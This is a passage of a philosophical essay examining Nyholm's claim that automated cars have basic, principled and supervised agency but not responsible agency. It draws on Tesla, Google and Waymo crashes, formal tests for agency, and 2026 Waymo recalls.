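# What kind of agency an automated car has, and why it is not responsible agency

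## The four kinds of agency and the question they answer

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that is only acted on. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether machines can be agents, and the automated car is one of the machines they have argued about most. Its software steers, brakes and accelerates for sustained periods, with or without a person ready to take over. Nyholm (2017) argued in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that such a car pursues goals, follows rules and defers to human supervisors, but cannot answer for what it does. On this view, the car is a fairly sophisticated agent, but it is not the right party to blame when it hurts someone.

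### Two crashes in 2016

Nyholm starts from two accidents. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. The car had moved left within a wide lane to pass sandbags around a storm drain, and at about 2 mph it struck the side of the bus, which was going straight at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. The BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* reports that the test driver assumed the bus would slow down and so did not override the software. Other road users had been at fault in the earlier collisions, but this time Google stated that "we clearly bear some responsibility" and promised to improve the software's predictions of what large vehicles will do.

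The other crash killed the driver of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned left across the car's path, and the car went under the trailer. The driver had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed and following distance. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, data from the car showed that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake. The driver did nothing to avoid the truck either. His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the impact.

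Nyholm quotes Tesla as responding that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Those words are not in the Tesla post of 30 June 2016 that he cites, which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. In that post, Tesla pointed to the notice that drivers must accept before using Autopilot, which includes the words "you need to maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". The gist is similar, but the notice is an instruction that a driver can fail to follow, whereas "always in control" means that even an inattentive driver is in control. Tesla has since come closer to Nyholm's wording in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, where it wrote that the driver "is in control of the vehicle at all times", whether or not the steering function is on.

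The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, identified a wider range of causes. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of a car driver who relied too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long stretches. After a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the NTSB also faulted Tesla for not limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for.

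In both 2016 crashes, a person at the wheel could have intervened but did not. One company accepted part of the responsibility, while the other attributed it to its customer. A company's own statement is therefore weak evidence about who is responsible, and we have to look at what the machine and the people around it were doing.

### Why it matters whether the car is an agent

*Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"*, a piece of university teaching material, defines being morally responsible for an outcome as being a proper object of praise or blame for it. It traces part of the difficulty with automated cars to their unclear status as agents. If a drill injures someone, people look for fault in whoever used it, made it or failed to maintain it, not in the drill. When a machine seems to make its own decisions, it is less obvious that those people are responsible, and several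 philosophers have concluded that nobody may be. This is usually called a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the argument about weapons. Suppose an autonomous aircraft, for reasons of its own, bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its programmers could predict or control the act and the less the commander's orders determined it, so it becomes unfair to blame either. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not deploy such weapons. Nyholm presents him as believing that these robots really do act independently, which is a little stronger than what Sparrow wrote. Sparrow said he was agnostic about how autonomous real weapons are or will be, and he placed the ones that existed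 in 2007 well below the level of autonomy at which the problem arises.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that if manufacturers had to bear all the liability, they might stop developing a technology that could save lives. They add that if users had a duty to watch the road and intervene, the state would be blaming people for crashes they had no real chance of preventing, since few can stay alert for a danger that occurs once in a million kilometres or more. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. They would still hold manufacturers partly liable, and they accept a duty to intervene for as long as human intervention reduces accidents.

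A shared fund pays the victim, but it does not provide anyone to punish. Danaher starts from this problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and that as robots cause more of the harm, people will often fail to find one because the robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires and its makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. Strict liability, under which someone must pay without proof of fault, can close a gap in compensation but not this one. Danaher allows that blaming a manufacturer will sometimes be right, and claims only that it gets harder as machines do more without human input.

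All of these arguments rest on the machine's independence, but the word has a different meaning in each. For Sparrow, an independent machine acts on its own ends. Danaher borrows a measure called "autonomous power", which is how much a machine can do without human input or control. A remotely piloted drone has none, a landmine has very little and a self-driving car has a good deal. For Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, independence means that the person in the seat cannot react in time.

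Nyholm replies that unpredictability and lack of control do not by themselves remove anyone's responsibility. If the owner of a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm switches it on, knowing that they cannot predict or control it, the owner is clearly responsible for the damage. Nyholm argues that a responsibility gap arises only if the lack of control comes from a strongly independent kind of agency in the machine, so he asks which kind of agency a car has.

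The reply works well against Sparrow but less well against Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. Their worry about the duty to intervene depends on human attention and reaction times, so it would remain even if the car were not an agent. Settling what kind of agency the car has can therefore remove one reason for thinking that nobody is responsible, but it will not show that the person in the seat could have intervened.

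### The four kinds

Opinions differ widely about how much agency these machines have. Nyholm quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who writes that someone using an automated car can assume that "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". He also quotes a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, stating that there are "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". To decide between such views, he divides agency into kinds. Each is "domain-specific", meaning it need hold only within a limited field of activity, such as road traffic. The names below are shortened, and the definitions follow his closely.

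- Basic agency: pursuing goals on the basis of representations. A representation is an internal state that stands for how things are and guides behaviour accordingly.
- Principled agency: basic agency in which rules or principles regulate and constrain the pursuit of the goals.
- Supervised agency (in full, "supervised and deferential principled agency"): principled agency under the eye of some authority who can stop the agent, or to whom control can pass.
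- Responsible agency: pursuing goals in a way that is sensitive to representations and regulated by rules, together with the ability to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend or change one's conduct on the basis of one's principles or of principled criticism.

Nyholm illustrates basic agency with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A simple robot moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape. When it finds one, it moves it, for instance into a bucket, and when there are none, it keeps searching until one appears. The robot has basic agency because it pursues a goal and responds to what is in the room. This agency is called "domain-specific" because the robot may be unable to function anywhere else.

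Rules limit how an agent may pursue its goal. A footballer has the same goal as a machine built only to put the ball in the net, but the footballer may not pick the ball up and carry it over the line. Pettit's robot would also act within rules if its makers gave it a rule against, say, crossing a painted line, and it followed the rule even when the object it was trying to reach lay on the far side.

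Adding a referee, who watches the play and can stop it, changes neither the player's skills nor the player's knowledge of the rules. Supervised agency depends partly on the agent's relation to someone else, which is why Nyholm calls it "social." A machine can therefore gain or lose it without any change in its software. If the only person who could step in falls asleep, the car may keep driving exactly as it did, but it becomes unclear whether anyone is still supervising it.

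Responsible agency requires more of the agent than submitting to an authority, as a player does by stopping at the whistle. A responsible player grasps why the referee objected, and then either admits the foul or argues from the rules that there was none. Nyholm speaks here of "standing one's ground" on principles that one thinks others could also accept. People who argue in this way treat each other as equal enough to owe one another reasons, whereas supervision requires only that one party be able to overrule the other.

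Supervised and responsible agency each build on principled agency separately. Supervised agency adds an overseer, while responsible agency adds an ability, and its definition does not mention an overseer. An adult can have both at once, as an employee does, or can act responsibly with nobody watching. Neither adding supervisors to a car nor removing them all would bring it closer to being a responsible agent, one that can answer for itself.

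Nyholm's method is functionalist, meaning that he sorts agents by what they can do. He mentions another approach, going back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, which asks under which descriptions an action is intentional, or for what reasons the agent acted. He does not object to it in principle, but thinks it is better to look at functions first when dealing with machines. His approach makes the question testable, because one can examine what a car does. However, readers who believe that having a goal requires consciously wanting something will disagree with him about even basic agency. He also does not claim that his list is complete. He notes that followers of Kant would want to add the capacity to act on principles that one has adopted for oneself because they could be laws for everyone.

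According to Nyholm, an automated car has basic, principled and supervised agency, but not responsible agency. It has basic agency because it drives toward a destination, guided by its sensors and its internal model of its surroundings. It has principled agency because its makers program it to follow the traffic rules strictly. Its agency is supervised because the person inside, or the engineers who monitor its performance and update it, can always take over or correct it. But it is not a responsible agent, because it cannot discuss the reasons for and against its actions or take responsibility for them. Nyholm compares it in this respect to a small child, and infers that it acts in collaboration with people and not on its own.

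His answers are each about a paragraph long and cover automated cars in general. They are best read as claims to check against a particular car. The second would be in doubt if the car's software routinely exceeded the speed limit, and the third if nobody was in a position to stop the car.

### The machines, and which part of them to judge

The term "automated car" covers two different products. With driver assistance, the software steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time and correct its mistakes. Autopilot in 2016 was a driver assistance system. With a driverless service, a car carries passengers within a limited, mapped area, and nobody on board has a duty to drive.

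SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades how a person and software divide the driving, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the person keeps watch. Tesla puts Autopilot at Level 2. At Level 3 the software does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set limits, such as a district or a type of weather. At Level 5 the car would have no such limits.

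A car's level of automation mainly indicates where to look for a supervisor, not how much agency the car has. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may both have goals and rules in Nyholm's sense. The level also does not show who was supervising on a given day. Google was developing its software to drive without human help, but on the day of the bus crash a test driver sat in the front seat to grab the wheel if necessary.

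"The car" is also a loose name for what is being judged. Durt (2022), reviewing Nyholm's 2020 book on related themes, *Humans and Robots*, complained that it gives several definitions of a robot without settling on one. With cars, such looseness leads to mistakes, because "the car" could mean the driving system (the sensors, software and computers that do the driving), the fleet together with the staff who monitor and help it, or the company.

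In the Google crash, critics had something to object to, and Google conceded part of their point and committed to changing how its cars treat buses. This looks much like responsible agency on the company's part. The driving system did none of it; engineers changed the software. Someone who confuses the company with the software may credit the software with its makers' contrition, or may conclude that nobody can answer for the crash because the software can't.

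Whether an automated car's agency is supervised also depends on what we count as the agent. A staff member who can stop a car from a control room is outside the driving system, and so can supervise it. But if the agent is the whole fleet, including its staff, that person is part of it, and the fleet would need some further authority over it, such as the police or a regulator, to count as supervised. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), a paper in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, examines whether people and robots can together form a "hybrid" agent that is morally responsible. Even if they can, it would not follow that the software alone is responsible for anything.

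Nyholm's four answers fit the driving system rather than the company behind it. He places the engineers outside the car, as its supervisors. His final answer is that the car lacks responsible agency, and he would be unlikely to say the same of a company, whose people can argue, apologise and change their minds.

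## Testing whether the car pursues goals on the basis of what it senses

Nyholm attributes basic agency, the pursuit of goals on the basis of representations, to automated cars in general. To judge whether a particular car has it, someone needs to know what to look for inside the car and what would count as its absence. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more detailed test in *Group Agency* (2011). The book is mostly about companies, courts and states, but its motivating example is a robot that scans a table top and stands fallen bottles upright.

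List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the test and counts driverless cars among the artificial systems it might apply to. An entity is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are.
- It has motivational states, which encode how things should be.
- It can act on its surroundings on the basis of both, so as to bring about what the motivational states call for.

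The robot has a state that registers a bottle lying on its side, a state that specifies upright bottles, and a gripper that it uses when the two states don't match. If every bottle is already standing, it correctly does nothing.

Like Nyholm's method, the test is functionalist. A state counts as a representation or a goal because of what it does in the system, whatever it consists of. A number in a computer's memory represents the distance to the car ahead if the sensors normally set it to match that distance and the rest of the software uses it as a distance, for example by braking when it shrinks. Both conditions are necessary. If the software only wrote the number to a log file that no other part of it read, the number would record the distance but would not affect how the car drives, so it would not help the car pass the test.

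### From the sensors to the brakes

Driving software has traditionally worked in stages, which makes the test fairly easy to apply. Cameras supply images, radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software picks out objects in this data and labels them as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on. A tracker then links detections over time, for example by matching a cyclist in the current frame to the same cyclist a tenth of a second earlier, and estimates speed and heading from the change in position. When the cyclist passes behind a van, a good tracker keeps estimating the cyclist's position even though no sensor can detect the cyclist.

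The prediction stage extends these tracks over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The cyclist may carry straight on or pull out around a parked car. The planner generates possible paths for the car itself, scores each one for progress, comfort and risk of collision, and picks the best. The score can also take traffic rules into account. A controller converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

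The tracked and predicted objects and the car's estimate of its own position are representational states in List and Pettit's sense. The destination and the planner's scoring are the motivational states. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides a self-driving car's goals into two kinds. A transient goal, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, ends once the car reaches it. An invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, is one the car has to maintain whatever else it is doing.

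The third condition needs a small adjustment for invariant goals. In the 2011 version, an agent intervenes when its surroundings don't match its goal, as when a bottle has fallen over. A car whose goal is "no collision" would be too late if it waited for a mismatch. It has to compare the goal with a predicted future, so the prediction stage is part of what makes the car an agent. The passenger chooses the destination and engineers choose the scoring, but basic agency requires only that the car pursue goals, wherever they come from.

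### Changing only the representation

The best evidence that a state guides behaviour is that the behaviour changes when the state changes and everything else stays the same. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) toward a stationary object in its lane. Its goal is to stop at least 2 metres short, and it starts to brake once the steady deceleration needed for that reaches 2.5 m/s². At speed $v$, with the object at distance $d$ and a required gap $g$, the deceleration needed is

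$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d-g)}$$

The planner has no access to the true distance. It uses the distance that the tracker supplies.

| True distance | Distance in the tracker | Required gap | Deceleration needed, as computed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 m | 2 m | 2.6 m/s² | brakes |
| 30 m | 60 m | 2 m | 1.2 m/s² | keeps its speed |
| no object | 30 m | 2 m | 2.6 m/s² | brakes |
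| 40 m | 40 m | 2 m | 1.9 m/s² | keeps its speed |
| 40 m | 40 m | 12 m | 2.6 m/s² | brakes |

The car acts on its representation of its surroundings even when that representation is wrong. If the tracker puts an object at 60 metres when it is really at 30, the car drives on, although the road, the brakes and the goal are the same as when it brakes. If the error lasts two seconds, the car has 6 metres left. Even if it then brakes at 8 m/s², about the maximum for tyres on a dry road, it hits the object at about 7 m/s. The car also brakes for objects that are in the tracker but do not exist, which drivers call phantom braking.

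The last two rows test the goal in the same way. The tracker is right in both, and the rows differ only in the required gap, which engineers have raised from 2 metres to 12, as they might near a school.

An engineer can run this experiment on a real driving system by replaying a recorded drive in simulation and editing one entry in the list of tracked objects. If editing the entry never changes how the car drives, the car was not driving on the basis of that entry, regardless of how the entry is labeled.

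### When one network replaces the stages

Some developers instead use an end-to-end design, training a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Sifakis sees growing interest in moving from these designs to modular ones, because people want to understand an agent's behaviour as a combination of perception, reasoning, decision-making and memory. Both kinds of car are on the road, so the test has to work for both.

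An end-to-end network may have no list of objects to edit. It can still have representations, since a functionalist does not require each state to have its own line in the code, but the evidence is harder to get. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that estimates a quantity such as the distance to the car ahead from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers also have to alter the activity so that the probe gives a different distance, and see whether the braking changes accordingly. Without that step, they can't rule out that the activity has no effect on the driving, like the number in the unread log file.

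Goals are even harder to identify, because imitation learning trains a network to match what human drivers did, and the finished network need not contain any separate state that stands for "do not collide". The route is easier to identify because it is usually an input, and changing it changes where the car turns. So there may be good evidence that such a car pursues its destination, while the only evidence that it pursues safety is that it tends to drive safely. Perhaps its makers pursued safety when they chose the training data, and the car merely has the resulting habits.

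Sifakis complains that researchers mostly evaluate the cognitive properties of AI systems by their behaviour. An outsider often has little else to go on with an end-to-end car, but some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of goals than others. If roadworks block one street and the car reaches the same place by another, on streets that were not in its training data, its behaviour is harder to explain as habit than if it had followed a familiar route well.

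### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that leaves the cause open, reconstructs the events from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph when it braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

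In a blog post, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo wrote that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the speed at impact as 6 mph and records that the car was within its operating domain, the set of conditions for which Waymo has approved it. The investigators have confirmed the initial speed and the braking, but so far only Waymo has given the moment of detection.

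This is the sequence the test would lead one to expect. The car drove on while the SUV hid the girl, and changed its behaviour within a fraction of a second once the software registered her. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 8 m/s² takes about 0.6 seconds and 3 metres. The crash is decent evidence that a representation guided the car. It is weaker evidence of a goal, since a simple emergency brake that reacts to anything close ahead would have left much the same record. One would need the predicted paths and the alternatives the planner considered to tell the two apart.

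Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly there. At a constant braking rate, the distance a car covers while slowing is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point could therefore have stopped in that distance from any speed up to √253, or about 16 mph. This estimate is rough because the speeds are rounded and Waymo gave the impact speed only as "under 6". Still, the NTSB places the crash about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, and at 15 mph the same reaction would probably have been enough to stop the car in time.

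NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A cautious driver slows down for children who might be behind those vehicles. To do the same, a driving system would need a state that represents a possible pedestrian whom no sensor has detected, and a planner that gives that possibility some weight. A car can react well to everything it detects without having either, so a good braking record does not show that its representations are good enough for the street it is on.

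### The thermostat

A common objection to List and Pettit's test is that almost anything passes it, even a mechanical thermostat. A thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature, a dial that sets the desired temperature, and a switch that turns on the heating when the room is colder than that. If these parts are enough to make it an agent, we learn very little by calling a car an agent.

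One reply is to accept this result and treat agency as a matter of degree. The thermostat then has almost none, and the interesting question is how much the car has. List leans this way when he says that agents can vary considerably in capacity and sophistication, although he also suggests that some of the more limited artificial systems are best viewed as advanced tools. The thermostat's strip registers only the temperature of the air around it, whereas the car's tracker keeps an estimate of a cyclist the sensors have lost. The thermostat also has only one response to one kind of mismatch, while the car's planner can brake, change lanes or wait, and picks whichever best serves the goal at that moment.

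Accepting that a thermostat is a basic agent doesn't weaken Nyholm's argument about responsibility either, because he does not base any blame on basic agency. But it leaves the test without a lower limit, and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have proposed two formal ways to set one.

### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the fact that one can describe the same behaviour in two ways. A device description maps inputs to outputs: if the temperature is below the setting, start heating. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever best serves it: keep the temperature near the setting. They ask which kind of description better predicts what the system did. If $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over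 possible devices, and both kinds start out equally likely, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Their experiments use a triangle that moves about a grid containing four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. Each possible device is a table that determines the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are about 280 trillion such tables.

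Suppose the triangle, already heading north, makes ten moves north and ends on the red balloon. Each move was the only best one for reaching red, and none brought the triangle nearer to the other three balloons. In the paper's simplest version, the goal "reach red" gives this path a probability of 1/11, or 1/44 after the weight is shared among four goals. The devices give it about 1/880, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 95%. If the balloon is instead halfway along the path, the triangle runs over it and makes five more moves north when the goal called for turning back. The devices give the path the same probability as before, but it is now so unlikely under the goal that the probability of agency drops to about 0.03%.

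The thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a device. A stone is clearly a device. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because one would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. At the other extreme, Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. This network reacts to the position on the board without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win at the game of go" is far shorter. The same reasoning would favour an agent description of an end-to-end driving network, even one that contains nothing an engineer could call a planner.

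That result calls for caution. Predicting a car's movements from its goal also requires a planning procedure and a model of traffic, which the short sentence about the goal leaves out. Orseau and colleagues point out that, on one standard way of weighing descriptions by length, a device description can always include the planning procedure, so it never has to exceed the goal description by more than the length of that procedure. This makes the car's lead over the thermostat real but limited. The probability is also subjective because it depends on how the observer weights the candidate descriptions at the start. Finally, the method considers only what the system actually did.

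### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to that last feature. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Judged by what it does, it reduces the flow very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

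They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the wrong side with probability 0.75, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the ice should then choose left in order to end up on the right, where the cheese still probably is. A mouse that changes its choice because the effect of choosing has changed is an agent on this criterion. The ice must change before the mouse settles on its policy, or the mouse has no chance to adapt.

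The thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold. It responds to changes in temperature, and so passes List and Pettit's test, but not to a change in what its switch does. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not.

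They reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects, but the finished policy generally is not an agent because it no longer changes. This matters for automated cars because their networks typically do not keep learning on the road. The company installs a trained network, which stays the same until the next update.

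Whether a frozen network can adapt depends on the change. Suppose rain halves the braking force, so an emergency stop from 12 m/s takes 18 metres instead of 9. A frozen network trained on both wet and dry roads may brake earlier when its cameras detect a wet surface. Its makers built in that adaptation, so it needs no further learning. But suppose a wiring fault reverses the steering. A human driver would probably notice within moments and could then learn to compensate at low speed. A frozen network that never met such a fault in training would keep steering the wrong way. So would a conventional planner, unless some part of the software re-estimates how the car responds to its commands. The ability to compensate therefore depends on whether a system revises its model of its own actions, and either design can be built to do so. Some networks also carry a memory of the last few seconds and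 can adjust to a change without altering their weights.

If a particular car fails Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent they would recognise is a larger system that includes the driving system, the training process and, in practice, the engineers who run it. When Google changed its software after the bus crash of 2016, this larger system adapted, whereas the car on the road that day could not. Nyholm's definition of basic agency requires only goal pursuit guided by representations, which a frozen network can have. The two verdicts would conflict only if "agent" meant the same in both. Kenton and colleagues chose their meaning to find out which goals are shaping a system's behaviour, so as to analyse its safety. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same criterion under the name "functional agency", to distinguish it from claims about experience.

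Meeting this criterion would also be evidence that the car represents causes and effects, because an agent that adapts well to many different changes must have some form of model of what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes an experiment that reconstructed the causal structure of a small simulated problem using only how interventions on the problem shifted an agent's choices. The reconstruction stayed accurate even when the agent often chose somewhat less than optimally. For a car, this suggests testing many altered conditions in simulation, since a single good response may be luck or habit.

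A third formal approach disregards a system's origins, so freezing a network would make no difference to the result. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is about whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a world it cannot fully observe, together with a goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of such a problem.) However, even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted this way, with supposed actions that never affect anything. To find out whether a car acts, one would also have to check that its states affect what happens on the road.

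### Standards that ask for less, or for more

Both DeepMind proposals draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his view, to take the intentional stance toward a thing is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict its behaviour on that basis. If this predicts a wide range of its behaviour well, Dennett counts the thing as an intentional system, whatever is inside it. Other road users take this stance toward automated cars all the time. A pedestrian who thinks "it has seen me, so it will stop" is predicting what the car will do by attributing a belief and a goal to it, and is usually right.

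List accepts such success as evidence of agency, but he holds that an agent must actually have the three kinds of state. The difference matters for a car driven by remote control. A pedestrian could predict its movements well by treating it as a rational agent, but the beliefs and goals behind them would be the remote driver's. List's view requires looking inside the car to find that out, which is a good reason to prefer his view when judging a real car. One can also predict a thing by assuming that it works as its designers intended, a third stance that Orseau and colleagues mention but set aside. Engineers often think about their cars this way, so they may have less need than the pedestrian to attribute beliefs and goals to a car.

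Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson proposed a different kind of standard, which Nyholm sets aside. For Davidson, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under some description, and it is intentional if a suitable belief and desire caused it in the right way. The same braking may be described as slowing down for a child, wearing out the brake pads or annoying the driver behind, but it is intentional only under the first description. A functionalist can apply this to a car with planning software, because the planner's score depended on the child and not on the brake pads. Davidson would have disagreed, since he held that only creatures with language have beliefs. Anscombe tied intentional action to a special sense of the question "Why?", which the agent can answer without observing what it is doing. An engineer can extract an answer from the car's logs, but the car does not give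 its reasons by this means.

*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* notes that some authors go further and require an agent to be able to justify its actions rationally. That is close to what Nyholm calls responsible agency, and a car can lack it while still having goals. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Infants and animals plainly do things, rather than merely having things happen to them, but an account modelled on adults who deliberate explains little of what they do.

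Other philosophers doubt that machines reach even the lowest level. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes the argument that acting means acting for reasons, that having reasons requires understanding or some kind of mind, and that machines have neither. It also offers the reply that primitive actions may not require reasons. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that philosophers typically expect an agent to have deliberated about goals it set for itself, while computer scientists accept a system that maps what it perceives to what it does, toward goals someone else defined. An automated car meets the computer scientists' standard but not the philosophers'. Spiegel does not think the boundary is absolute, and suggests that we might regard artificial agents as having intentions without moral responsibility, much as we regard infants and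 complex animals. *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* cites the philosopher Danielle Swanepoel's still stricter requirements: deliberative self-reflection, awareness of oneself in time, critical awareness of the environment and the violation of norms. Swanepoel concludes that AI falls short on at least two of the four.

This dispute is partly about words. *Generative models of living development* uses "agentic functionality" for the coordination of sensing and action relative to goals, and reserves "genuine agency" for beings with a first-person perspective. A car that passes List and Pettit's test has agentic functionality, and Nyholm's claims about it do not depend on whether it also has genuine agency.

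A harder objection comes from Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), which argues that it is incoherent to say an autonomous weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Either the machine is a real agent, in which case it bears responsibility and may also have rights or interests, or it is the physical embodiment of decisions that people have made together. Applied to cars, this argument would rule out Nyholm's middle position, that a car can pursue goals without being responsible for what it does. The best evidence for a middle position is the small child, who pursues a toy across the room on the basis of what it sees and is not to blame for what it knocks over. Robillard could answer that children, unlike cars, are on their way to being responsible and have interests of their own. But he would then be conceding that something can pursue goals without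 being responsible, at least for a time, which is all that the middle position requires.

Alexis Fritz and colleagues, in *Moral Agency without Responsibility?* (2020), would restrict the words "agent" and "agency" to human beings. They acknowledge that what computers do has moral significance, but want to describe it as a distinct kind of causal contribution because they worry that using the same words for both blurs human responsibility. This is a serious worry, since "the car decided" can be a convenient thing for a manufacturer to say after a crash. But it does not show that the car lacks the states that List and Pettit describe. Someone who shares the worry can report the same findings without calling the car an agent, by saying that the software registered a pedestrian, its scoring penalised collisions, and it braked for that reason.

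### Standing water

All of Nyholm's definitions contain the phrase "within certain limited domains", and a recall in spring 2026 shows one such limit. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

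The software had registered the hazard but responded inadequately, whereas in the worked example the car acted sensibly on a tracker error that misplaced an object. Waymo's filing leaves the space for the cause blank, so we can only list possibilities. The software may have registered water without a usable estimate of its depth, the planner may have put too small a penalty on entering it, or slowing down may have been the only response the engineers had provided. Each would be a failure to meet a different one of List and Pettit's three conditions. A car may therefore satisfy all three for pedestrians and traffic but fail one of them for water.

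On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy and said that it was still developing a final one. The company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The interim remedy limited the cars' domain more closely to what the driving system could already do, but did not improve their ability to judge water. The limits of a car's agency are in this sense partly administrative, and they can change overnight even if the car would still behave the same way in a flood. Anyone who attributes basic agency to a car therefore has to specify the places, weather and software version to which the claim applies.

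A further recall in June 2026, of nearly 4,000 robotaxis, concerned construction zones rather than water. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. To a human driver, a closed ramp is an ordinary obstacle on the way to the same destination.

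## Testing whether rules constrain the driving

A barrier across a ramp is an obstacle, but it also marks a rule against entering, which holds even if the road behind it is clear. A car that only pursued its destination would have no reason to respect that rule. Nyholm credits automated cars with principled agency, meaning agency governed by rules, because their makers program them to follow the traffic rules strictly. Three recalls of Waymo's cars between December 2025 and November 2026 provide a fairly detailed test of that premise, but the test depends on what it takes for a rule to constrain a car.

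### Conforming to a rule and following it

Suppose a car is driving at 25 mph, the speed limit, only because the truck in front is doing 25. Its speed conforms to the rule, but the rule plays no part in producing it. Now suppose that the car's software reads the limit and rejects any path that would exceed it. This car would slow down if the sign changed to 20, so the rule governs its driving. A human driver who follows the rule also treats it as a standard for her own conduct. If she notices that she is doing 32, she concludes that she has made a mistake.

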